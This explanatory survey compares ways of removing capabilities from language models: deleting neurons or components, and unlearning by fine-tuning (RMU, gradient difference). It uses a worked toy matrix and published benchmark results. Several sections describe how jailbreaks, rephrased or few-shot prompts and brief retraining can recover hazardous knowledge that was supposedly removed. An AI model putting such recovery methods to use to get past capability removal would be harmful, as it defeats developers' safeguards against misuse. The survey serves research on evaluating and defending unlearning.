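# Removing Capabilities from Neural Networks by Deleting Parts, Compared with Unlearning by Fine-Tuning

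## Two ways to remove a capability, and the two tests they face

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Training on a very large amount of text gives it abilities that nobody chose individually, such as writing Python, dating a treaty, or explaining how a virus copies itself. Sometimes a developer wants to remove one of these abilities without changing the rest. Researchers call this removal machine unlearning. Here, a capability is anything a model can do or recall, as measured on a dataset.

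The first motive came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take that right to cover models trained on the data as well, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe this reading as still open to debate. The other main motive is preventing misuse. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get past the refusal with prompts known as jailbreaks. A model without the dangerous knowledge could not provide it even then. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning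 for AI Safety*, consider privacy the more promising application, because a deletion request concerns particular data, whereas a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge it still has.

A fact in a model has no known location, so it can't be deleted as easily as a record in a database. Bogen and colleagues point out that the dependable way to keep a document from influencing a model is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive, and that even the new model may produce similar content by generalizing from the remaining data. Two cheaper methods start from the finished model. One deletes the parts of the network that support a capability, and the other trains the network further until the capability no longer shows. Whether deletion removes the capability more completely than further training, and with less harm to the rest of what the model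 can do, depends a good deal on how one measures completeness and harm.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Training adjusts a network's weights, which are plain numbers arranged in matrices, and then leaves them fixed. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from an input on the way to its answer, and they differ from input to input. A neuron is one position in a list of activations, together with the weights that lead into it and out of it. Much of a language model consists of feed-forward layers, for which Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, give a formula of this form:

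f(z) = W₂ σ(W₁ z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is the incoming list of activations, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of σ(W₁ z + b₁) is the activation of one neuron.

A single matrix, without the σ, is enough to show how the methods of removal differ. Let it hold two skills, A and B:

W = uA vAᵀ + uB vBᵀ

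The term uA vAᵀ takes the dot product of an input x with vA and returns that multiple of uA. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes this as reading the direction vA and writing the direction uA. Let uA and uB be perpendicular unit vectors, and let vA = (1, 0) and vB = (0.6, 0.8), which are also unit vectors. Because vA and vB have a dot product of 0.6, each skill's input also produces some of the other skill's output. W turns vA into uA + 0.6uB and vB into 0.6uA + uB. With uA and uB as the output axes, the rows of W are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

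Suppose we want to remove skill A and keep skill B. The input vA is then the forget set, which contains examples of what we want to remove, and vB is the retain set, the data on which performance should stay the same. In real experiments, both sets are collections of text. Pochinkov and Schoots, for example, used computer code as the forget set and general text as the retain set. Li and colleagues' forget set for biology consisted of the research papers on which they had based their hazardous questions. They had also gathered harmless biology texts to retain, but their method worked better with general Wikipedia text, because texts similar to the forget set risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned. Using Wikipedia has a drawback, which appears in tests of knowledge that lies between the two sets.

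### Deleting neurons, weights or components

Every kind of deletion depends on localization, which means identifying which parts of a network support a capability. The kinds differ in the size and shape of the part they remove.

Pochinkov and Schoots delete whole neurons, choosing those that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. They set each neuron's incoming weights, outgoing weights and constant to zero, so it contributes nothing on any input. Edit (a) is the counterpart in the two-skill matrix. It zeroes the first input coordinate, which wipes out the first column of W, including the entry 0.6, which belongs to skill B.

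A finer method removes individual weights. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, ablate weights throughout a model's layers, meaning they set them to zero and observe what changes. They compare each ablation with a matched control, which removes equally many weights of similar size from outside the chosen region. Without the control, a drop in performance might only reflect the number of weights removed. In the toy matrix, one could remove A by zeroing the entry 1 and keeping the 0.6 below it, but only because the output axes happen to lie along uA and uB. If the axes were rotated, both numbers in the first column would mix the two skills, and no single weight would isolate A.

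Components avoid this dependence on the axes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents, each with the same read-and-write form as uA vAᵀ. Deleting a subcomponent means subtracting it from the matrix. Edit (b) on the toy matrix subtracts uA vAᵀ and leaves uB vBᵀ intact, however the axes are oriented. The pieces are hard to find because training produces only their sum, and a matrix can be split into rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways.

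Bushnaq and colleagues allow more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it requires giving the features directions that are not all perpendicular. One neuron may then take part in several unrelated computations, so deleting it harms them all. The toy matrix has only two skills in two dimensions, so it is not in superposition, but the directions of its skills overlap, as some must in superposition.

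### Training the capability away

Further training changes the weights in small steps. A loss measures how badly the model predicts some data, the gradient is the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest, and ordinary training steps the other way. Gradient-based unlearning reverses the sign for the forget set. The combined loss is

L = L(retain) − λ · L(forget)

where λ is a positive number that sets how hard to push. Lowering L makes predictions on the forget set worse while it keeps those on the retain set good. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the same loss in a slightly different scaling, under the name gradient difference.

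The second term has no lower bound, because predictions can always get worse. Barez and colleagues report that gradient ascent on the forget set tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge along with the target. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) stop training once the forget loss slightly exceeds that of a model that never saw the forget data, because they regard any further rise as general damage to the model.

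For the retain term, some of the methods that Barez and colleagues survey instead keep the KL divergence between the edited model and the original low on retained text. KL divergence measures how much the edited model's predicted probabilities differ from the original's. If the original gives each possible next word a probability p and the edited model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the words. It is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. If the original gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the edited model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Keeping the divergence low is stricter than requiring the right answer to stay the most probable, because it also penalizes a loss of confidence.

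Li and colleagues took a different approach with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which works on activations inside the model and ignores its final predictions. Write h(t) for the activations of the model under training at one chosen layer, on token t (a token is a word or piece of a word), and h₀(t) for those of the original. Fix a random direction u of length 1 and a scale c. Then

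L(forget) = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the forget set

L(retain) = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the retain set

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a single fixed, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values, and α sets the balance between the two. Neither term can fall below zero, so the loss doesn't push the weights away without limit. Li and colleagues update only the chosen layer and the two before it. Their experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing large activations on hazardous text from an early layer. On Zephyr-7B, an open model from 2023, RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 58.1% to 57.1%.

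Fine-tuning with any of these losses can update all the weights or only a few. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to each matrix, made of a few read-and-write pairs. Kum and colleagues use sixteen pairs per matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. *K-Bench* (2026) lists an unlearning method, LoKU, that trains only such additions.

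Edit (c) trains the toy matrix further, with a target output of zero on vA and the old output on vB, which is RMU with c = 0. In this example, exactly one matrix brings both losses to zero. Its first column is zero, and its second is 0.75uA + 1.25uB, because 0.8 times that column has to equal the old output, 0.6uA + uB. The new matrix differs from W by a single read-and-write pair, so a LoRA addition of the smallest possible size could learn the whole edit. W itself would then stay unchanged, and removing the addition would restore skill A.

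### Precision: damage at an equal level of forgetting

Papers on unlearning usually report accuracy on the forget set first. Low accuracy there does not show that a method is precise, because a wrecked model also scores low. A matrix of zeros, for example, has completely lost skill A, but it has also lost skill B. Li and colleagues compared RMU with other methods, including SCRUB. SCRUB lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 43.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.43.

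A method is precise if it causes little collateral damage, meaning loss of performance on anything other than the target. A fair comparison holds the level of forgetting equal, because otherwise the method that removes the least will look the most precise. Wybitul and colleagues run each method at several settings, plot the rise in retain loss against the rise in forget loss, and compare the curves where forget loss has risen by 0.4.

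Wybitul and colleagues used this measure to test an old suspicion about entanglement, the degree to which two capabilities share representations or parameters. They trained six small models (254 million parameters) on Wikipedia, separating biology from everything else inside the network to different degrees, and then unlearned biology from each with three gradient-based methods. At the same level of forgetting, under two of the methods, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on retained text as the most entangled model. Under the third, the most entangled model lost about 1.3 times as much as the best-separated ones, with overlapping error margins. They acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other things in the models too, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

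In the toy matrix, entanglement is the overlap of 0.6 between vA and vB. If vB were (0, 1), the three edits would produce the same matrix and harm nothing. With the overlap, they produce different matrices. The table gives the output on vA after each edit, and the length of the change in output on two other inputs.

| Edit | Output on vA | Change on vB | Change on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Zero the first input coordinate | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
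| (b) Delete the component uA vAᵀ | 0.6uB | 0.60 | 0 |
| (c) Fit zero on vA, hold vB fixed | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

All three edits stop vA from producing any uA, so by that measure they forget equally. By the stricter standard of zero output, component deletion forgets less, because skill B's component still produces 0.6uB from vA. On the retained input vB, zeroing the coordinate removes 0.6uA + 0.36uB from the output, a change of length 0.70. Deleting the component removes only 0.6uA. Further training leaves the output for vB unchanged because the training held it fixed.

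The input (0, 1) belongs to neither set, and on it the ranking reverses. Skill A contributed nothing to the second column, so neither deletion changes that column. Further training had to enlarge it to make up for the missing first column, which changes the output on (0, 1) by 0.87, the largest change in the table. A method can look perfect on the data used to train it and still do the most harm on other inputs, so a retain set used in training cannot be used to determine which method is more precise.

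The same gap appears in full-sized models. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) used a language model to generate "boundary" questions, which are safe, expert-level questions close to the hazardous topics, with a hundred for each field. After RMU removed hazardous biology from Zephyr-7B, MMLU accuracy dropped only from 58.7% to 57.6%, but accuracy on the boundary questions dropped from 98% to 47%. A human expert checked only the cybersecurity questions, so the exact biology figure is uncertain. Still, a few bad questions are unlikely to explain a drop of about half.

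Unlearning can also damage a model's answers to questions that are worded like those it was trained to forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, unlearn the Challenger disaster, then asked it similarly worded questions about other things, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Gradient difference cut correct answers to such questions from 36% to 6%. The training data was partly at fault. When Peleg and colleagues used data that marked the boundary between what to forget and what to keep, average accuracy on all retained questions after gradient difference rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the untouched model. Comparing deletion with fine-tuning on poor data therefore favours deletion unfairly.

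### Completeness: whether the capability stays gone

A model can score at chance on the forget set and still contain everything it needs to answer correctly. *K-Bench* points out that the usual scores assume answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, separates suppression, in which the model merely stops producing the content under ordinary prompts, from true forgetting, in which it behaves like a model trained from scratch without the forget data. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression. The practical test of completeness is whether the removal withstands attempts to recover the capability. From weakest to strongest, these attempts are rephrasing the question, putting examples in the prompt, and retraining.

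Some unlearning methods fail when questions are rephrased. Peleg and colleagues took 25 facts about the Challenger disaster and asked for each in several ways. A direct question names the disaster and asks for the fact, a reverse question gives the fact and asks for the disaster, and an indirect question leaves out the name, so the model has to identify the event from its date or circumstances. A fact counts as forgotten only if no phrasing recovers it. After unlearning with RMU, Llama-3.2-3B still produced one of the 25 facts (4%) under direct questions, and all 25 when every phrasing was counted. With the better training data, no phrasing recovered any fact after unlearning with JensUn or its successor JensUn++, which differ in design from RMU.

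Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Diamant and colleagues use question-and-answer pairs that get progressively closer to the forbidden topic, ending with pairs from the forget set itself, to imitate a user who already knows part of the subject. They also test jailbreaks. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and another method, simNPO, had similar accuracy on the plain biology questions, at 25.0% and 26.1%. The most successful jailbreak raised RMU's accuracy only to 28.1% but raised simNPO's to 60.1%, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

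RMU's resistance in that experiment is somewhat suspect, though, because MMLU accuracy had fallen from 60.1% to 40.2%, and accuracy on the boundary questions from 100% to 26%. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) states that a model whose general usefulness has collapsed is not meaningfully robust. A low score after an attack therefore supports a method only if the model can still perform other tasks.

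The strongest of these attempts is the relearning test, in which an attacker briefly retrains the model to see how fast and how fully the capability returns. The attacker's data may come from the forget set, the retain set or a mixture. If retraining on the forget set restores the capability, the model may have kept the knowledge or learned it again from the retraining data. To distinguish these possibilities, Deeb and Roger collected facts that do not help one to guess each other, applied unlearning to all of them, retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Any knowledge that returned on the 157 must have survived the unlearning, and in their experiments most of the knowledge did return.

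Their standard for real removal is strict. If a model unlearns the year the World Health Organization was founded, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the true year were 1949 instead of 1948. Training the model to refuse to answer would fail this standard, because the date would still be in the weights.

We can work through a relearning test on the toy matrix by hand. Let W′ be the matrix after any of the three edits. We retrain it on the single input vA, with the original output y = uA + 0.6uB as the target. The loss is half the squared error, ½‖W′vA − y‖². Its gradient is (W′vA − y)vAᵀ, and a step of size 1 subtracts this gradient from W′.

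After edit (a), the output on vA is zero, so the step adds (uA + 0.6uB)vAᵀ, which restores the missing first column and makes the matrix W again. After edit (b), the output is 0.6uB and the error is uA, so the step adds back the deleted component, uA vAᵀ, and the result is again exactly W. After edit (c), the step restores the correct output on vA, but the second column keeps its enlarged value. The matrix is therefore not W, and the output on vB, which was correct before the step, is now off by 0.70. An attacker who wanted both skills would have to include vB in the retraining. In this example, deletion gives no protection against retraining, and it makes the repair cleaner than edit (c) does.

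Yet deletions (a) and (b) removed more, leaving no trace of the direction uA in the matrix. After (c), the second column still contains 0.75uA. It must, because the output that the edit had to preserve contains 0.6uA. When two skills overlap in this way, an edit cannot keep one exactly and erase the other entirely. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in general terms, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that how much information is left does not determine how fast a capability returns. One of their constructions, which closely resembles the toy example, is a linear model whose output carries no information about the right answer but which recovers in one gradient step.

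The toy example leaves out most of what makes the question hard for real networks. It has no nonlinearity, so with an input of length 1 and a suitable step size, its gradient step lands exactly on the target. In a real network, each step changes which neurons are active, which alters the effect of the next step. The toy also has only one layer. In a deep model, other parts can take over the work of a deleted one, so Pochinkov and Schoots prune a little at a time and measure again after each round. Finally, the toy's forget set is a single input, so the retraining example contains the whole of skill A. Someone retraining a real model has examples of only a small part of the capability, and is mainly interested in whether the rest returns too.

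## Deleting neurons that serve one skill

Zeroing an input coordinate of the toy matrix damaged skill B because both skills used that coordinate. Deleting neurons from a language model does less harm to its other skills when more of its neurons matter a great deal for one skill and little for the rest. Pochinkov and Schoots ran an early systematic test of this on four families of language model: Meta's OPT and Galactica (both from 2022), EleutherAI's Pythia (2023) and RoBERTa (2019). The models have between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters and are old and small by 2026 standards, so the exact results may not carry over to current models.

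### Scoring the neurons

Most neurons in these models have activations near zero on most inputs. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as a neuron's resting value and call a neuron important for a dataset if its activations there depart from zero. Writing z(d) for the neuron's activation on token d of a dataset, they try four measures of importance:

I_freq = the share of tokens on which z(d) > 0

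I_abs = the average of |z(d)|

I_rms = the square root of the average of z(d)²

I_std = the standard deviation of z(d)

The score that decides which neurons to delete is a ratio:

Score = I(forget set) / (I(retain set) + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron's absolute activation averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text, its score is about 6. A second neuron that averages 3.0 on code and 2.0 on text scores 1.5, so it is deleted later than the first even though it is more active on code. The ratio therefore ranks neurons by how specific they are to code. It ignores their outgoing weights, so two equally active neurons get the same score even if one of them barely affects the output. The score takes little compute. It needs no gradients, and 100,000 tokens and a single consumer graphics card were enough for these experiments. I_abs gave the most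 reliable results, and the main experiments use it.

Each round of pruning computes the scores, deletes the highest-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons and measures accuracy on both datasets. After 50 rounds no feed-forward neurons remain. A run produces a curve of accuracy against neurons deleted, and a developer would stop when the loss of accuracy on retained text became unacceptable.

### Self-repair

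The loop recomputes its scores to allow for self-repair, the tendency of other parts to take over from a deleted one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, demonstrated self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, with that layer's output from a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally push that answer down, pushed less. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit, the raw score the model converts into a probability.

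In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, one at a time from Pythia and other models. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, and this is called self-repair. They found that the repair is usually partial and varies widely from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the head's own contribution. Perhaps 30% of it comes from layer normalization, which divides the model's running total by its overall size. Removing a head's contribution tends to shrink the total, so dividing by the smaller size makes everything that remains larger.

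Some of this compensation may be a by-product of how the layers normally work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer cancels part of what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing has been deleted. The strength of the cancellation depends on how much the previous layer wrote. All of this happens while the model processes a single input and involves no learning, so it differs from recovery through retraining.

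Importance scores from the intact model can thus miss the parts that take over later. Recomputing the scores made little difference at first, however, when Pochinkov and Schoots compared repeatedly scoring and deleting neurons in OPT-1.3B with deleting the same number all at once. The single deletion did slightly better, by roughly the statistical error. It went wrong only at heavy pruning, where accuracy on code rose again as more neurons were deleted.

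### What forgetting code costs

In their main experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots removed a model's ability to predict code while keeping its ability to predict general text. The general text came from the Pile, a large public collection, with the GitHub material filtered out. They measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. In OPT-6.7B, deleting enough neurons to cut accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. A milder cut had a better ratio, lowering accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on general text. The most specialized neurons are deleted first, so each further loss of accuracy on code comes with a larger loss on general text.

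Perplexity shows a similar pattern. It is the exponential of the average loss, and a perplexity of 12 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Perplexity rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. On a logarithmic scale, the rise on code was six times as large, which shows clear selectivity. Yet a doubling is still substantial damage. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, whose perplexity on the Pile is about 12, it would mean choosing among 25 tokens instead of 12. Some of the apparent damage may be due to code that the filter missed, though Pochinkov and Schoots expect only a slight improvement from better filtering.

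Selectivity also depended on the pair of skills. Python separated less well from other languages than code did from text, as one would expect if programming languages share neurons. In image classifiers, recognizing birds separated well from recognizing everything else.

### Feed-forward neurons, attention neurons and dropout

Each entry in the list of values that an attention head passes on can also be treated as a neuron. Pochinkov and Schoots ran the same 50-round loop on these neurons and recorded the largest gap at any point between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in text accuracy. A larger gap means a more selective deletion. Deleting whole attention heads gave much smaller gaps than deleting either kind of neuron.

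| Model | Dropout in training | Gap, feed-forward neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 10% | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 10% | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | none | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Feed-forward neurons could be pruned more selectively than attention neurons in three of the four models. The exception was Pythia, the only one trained without dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill redundantly over more neurons, making skills harder to separate. After seeing the opposite, they suggested that dropout makes neurons more specialized, and that applying it to attention neurons might make those easier to prune selectively too.

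The evidence for this is thin. Only one family lacks dropout, and the families also differ in their training data and design. And Pythia is not less separable everywhere, since its attention neurons have the largest gap of the four. Some support for the hypothesis comes from Pona (2023), whose post *Superposition and Dropout* found that dropout generally reduces superposition in small artificial networks, with exceptions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that dropout cut the number of features in small networks by up to half, and attributes this to each surviving feature taking up several neurons, which leaves room for fewer features. Spreading features across neurons in this way would make pruning harder. *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that a code in which neurons serve several purposes can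 recover from dropout, whereas one with a single neuron per feature loses information. On that view, dropout should make neurons less specialized.

A direct test would be to prune two versions of the same model, one trained with dropout and one without. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes such models, including versions of Pythia, but compares their performance and how easily they can be edited, not how they respond to pruning. Its results favour training without dropout, which is already the usual practice for large models. If the hypothesis is right, current models should therefore resemble Pythia more than OPT, and the best figures for selective pruning come from a kind of model that doesn't represent them.

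### Against fine-tuning: toxic text

Two experiments by Pochinkov and Schoots compare pruning with further training. In one, the target is toxic text from GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, and the rival is task arithmetic. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this method, which begins by making the model worse. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning on toxic comments. The difference

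τ = θ₁ − θ₀

is called a task vector, and the edited model has the weights θ₀ − λτ, with the scale λ chosen on separate data. The edit moves the weights in the opposite direction from the one that taught toxicity.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned attention neurons in steps of 0.5% until perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.5, the same rise that task arithmetic had caused. They had to remove 6.5% of the neurons to reach it. Matching the damage is a fair way to compare the two methods, but they quoted the task-arithmetic results from Ilharco and colleagues instead of rerunning the method. Their own measurements of the unedited model differ from the quoted figures.

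| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Mean toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, quoted | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Task arithmetic, quoted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Unedited, remeasured | 3.5% | 0.08 | 18.0 |
| Selective pruning | 0.3% | 0.02 | 18.5 |

Neither method clearly reduced toxicity more than the other. Relative to their own starting points, pruning cut the share of toxic texts about twelvefold and task arithmetic cut it sixfold, but pruning cut mean toxicity fourfold and task arithmetic cut it sixfold. Each percentage is based on 1,000 generated texts, so the final shares represent only three toxic texts for pruning and eight for task arithmetic.

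Fine-tuning also has stronger methods than task arithmetic. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors could not effectively reduce toxicity in LLaMA-2-7B without harming other abilities, and that subtracting only the part of the vector not shared with other fine-tuned models worked better. Ilharco and colleagues had tried gradient ascent on toxic comments, which eliminated toxic output but raised perplexity above ten billion. None of the methods in this comparison used a loss with a retain term.

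Pruning can also destroy a model's general abilities. On LLaMA-2-7B, deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward and 0.5% of the attention neurons cut the share of toxic texts from 1.5% to zero and lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam only from 33.6% to 33.0%. A second deletion of the same size sent MMLU accuracy to zero and perplexity above 100,000. The collapse did not occur when Pochinkov and Schoots pruned attention neurons alone. They suspect it came from losing a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which upsets layer normalization. A much smaller cut can reduce toxicity, at least in a small model. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) reports that severing 12 of the 11,611 connections between GPT-2 Small's components made its text less toxic and left it coherent.

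### Against fine-tuning: classes of images

The other experiment removes one class, rockets or mushrooms, from a vision transformer that sorts CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. It compares selective pruning with six other methods, including retraining from scratch without the class, which serves as the ideal. Four others train the existing model further: ordinary fine-tuning on the other 99 classes; "bad teacher", which uses an incompetent model as a guide on the forget set; UNSIR, which trains on noise designed to maximize error and then repairs the damage; and amnesiac unlearning, which trains on random wrong labels.

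The sixth, selective synaptic dampening, needs no training and is a close relative of pruning. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, score individual weights by their Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to the data. It estimates how sensitive the output is to that weight. Write F_f for a weight's score on the forget set and F for its score on all the training data. The rule is

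if F_f > α·F, multiply the weight by the smaller of λ·F/F_f and 1

and otherwise leave it alone. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that matters 20 times as much for the forget set shrinks to a twentieth of its value, and one that matters five times as much doesn't change. Foster and colleagues started from a version that set the selected weights to zero. They gave it up because it treats a weight just over the threshold in the same way as one far beyond it.

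Foster and colleagues had already run most of the same comparison, so their results can be used to check the baselines. The table shows a vision transformer's accuracy, in percent, after its ability to recognize rockets was removed.

| Method | Rockets, Pochinkov and Schoots | Rockets, Foster and colleagues | Other classes, Pochinkov and Schoots | Other classes, Foster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
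| No edit | 93.9 | 94.7 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Fine-tuning on other classes | 60.1 | 0.5 | 85.5 | 80.8 |
| Bad teacher | 0.0 | 4.2 | 87.6 | 87.5 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 65.3 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.4 | 87.9 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Selective pruning | 0.0 | – | 89.4 | – |

Fine-tuning on the other classes leaves most of the model's ability to recognize rockets intact in one paper and erases it in the other, and UNSIR does the reverse. Settings such as the learning rate probably explain the difference, and neither result is strong evidence of how well a carefully tuned version would do. Fine-tuning is a weak baseline in any case, because its loss doesn't penalize the model for recognizing rockets.

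Amnesiac unlearning is the most consistent of the trained methods. It lost 3.0 points more on the other classes than selective pruning did, but in the runs by Foster and colleagues it was only 1.0 point behind dampening. Dampening and pruning did about equally well. After removing rockets, pruning kept half a point more accuracy on the other classes than dampening did, but after removing mushrooms, it left 3.0% accuracy on the forgotten class and dampening left none. The experiment suggests that editing weights without training is slightly more precise than the trained methods, and that deleting whole neurons has no particular advantage.

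Both papers also report a membership inference attack, a test of whether a model's outputs reveal that an image was in its training data. The attack flagged 3.8% of the rocket images after pruning and 0.8% after dampening, compared with 3.2% for the retrained model. Foster and colleagues argue that the goal should be to match the retrained model, because an unnaturally low figure can itself reveal that something was removed. By that standard, pruning did better on rockets and dampening did better on mushrooms, where the figures were 2.8% after pruning, 0.0% after dampening and 0.7% for the retrained model.

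### Eradicated or hidden

Pochinkov and Schoots hypothesize that methods like theirs are more likely to eradicate a behaviour than to hide it. The experiments above don't test this, because they all measure what the model does straight after the edit, and the attack on the image classifier looks only at outputs. A relearning test would have addressed the question, but Pochinkov and Schoots left it out because retraining large models is expensive. Later work has found that pruned concepts can reappear in other neurons during retraining. It is also unclear from their experiments whether removing coding ability erased the model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like a program.

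Work on newer models has come close to running the missing test. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 specialized for mathematics or code. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activation on the specialty and on other tasks, divided by its standard deviation. Deleting the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores reduced performance on the specialty to nearly zero, and the models produced incoherent text, but their output on dialogue and on questions about a passage stayed fairly similar.

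This supports the idea that specialized neurons exist outside the OPT generation. It is weaker evidence of precision, because similarity to the original output is a lenient measure. Siam and colleagues also excluded mathematics from the comparison tasks for the code models, and code from those for the mathematics models, since the two skills probably overlap. They retrained pruned models with LoRA, and performance recovered substantially. The 7-billion-parameter code model, for instance, went from 43% to 68% on a programming test, compared with 85% before pruning. But that model had lost the 35% of neurons that were *least* specific to code, so the retraining repaired incidental damage. It does not show whether coding ability would return after deleting the neurons that served it most.

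### Zeroing a neuron or adjusting it

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) criticize selective pruning in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model, they found two neurons that were highly active on programming keywords and also active on numbers, so deleting either could harm both skills. They propose two alternatives that act while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged.

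Neuron Adjust changes a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the unwanted skill. For each neuron, the method fits one bell curve to its values on the forget set, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f, and another to its values on the retain set, with μ_r and σ_r. These are the values before the nonlinear function σ. When a new value v arrives, the method computes its likelihood under each curve, p_f and p_r. If p_r is at least as large as p_f, v stays as it is. Otherwise, with probability p_f/(p_f + p_r), the method replaces v with

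v′ = μ_r − σ_r · (v − μ_f)/σ_f

For example, a neuron might have μ_f = 3 and σ_f = 1 on code, and μ_r = 0 and σ_r = 0.5 on mathematics. The value 4 is one standard deviation above the average for code, so it almost certainly becomes −0.5, one standard deviation below the average for mathematics. The value 0.2 is typical of mathematics and stays. Li, Sun and Weng apply this to the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose averages differ most between the two datasets.

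Key Space Detection records the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer on the forget set. It then defines a box centered on the average activations, extending α standard deviations in each direction along each neuron's axis. If the activations for a new input fall inside the box, the program stops the model and prints a message that the query is not valid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained nearly all the mathematics questions and none of the coding questions.

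The tests used grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short Python exercises (MBPP) on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Selective pruning could remove mathematics and keep coding. But when Li, Sun and Weng used it to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of neurons deleted. Neuron Adjust did better at this, though the retained skill declined slightly as the share of adjusted neurons grew. Key Space Detection did best. When used to remove both skills at once from Llama-3-70B, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 47.5% to 8.1% and on MBPP from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU accuracy went from 64.9% to 64.8%.

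Li, Sun and Weng attribute the failure of pruning to neurons that coding and mathematics share. Sharing may explain a loss of arithmetic, but it less naturally explains why such a small deletion would make the model produce nonsense. That looks more like the collapse of LLaMA 2 in the toxicity experiment, where the whole model seemed to depend on a few neurons with very large activations. Repeating the pruning but sparing such neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

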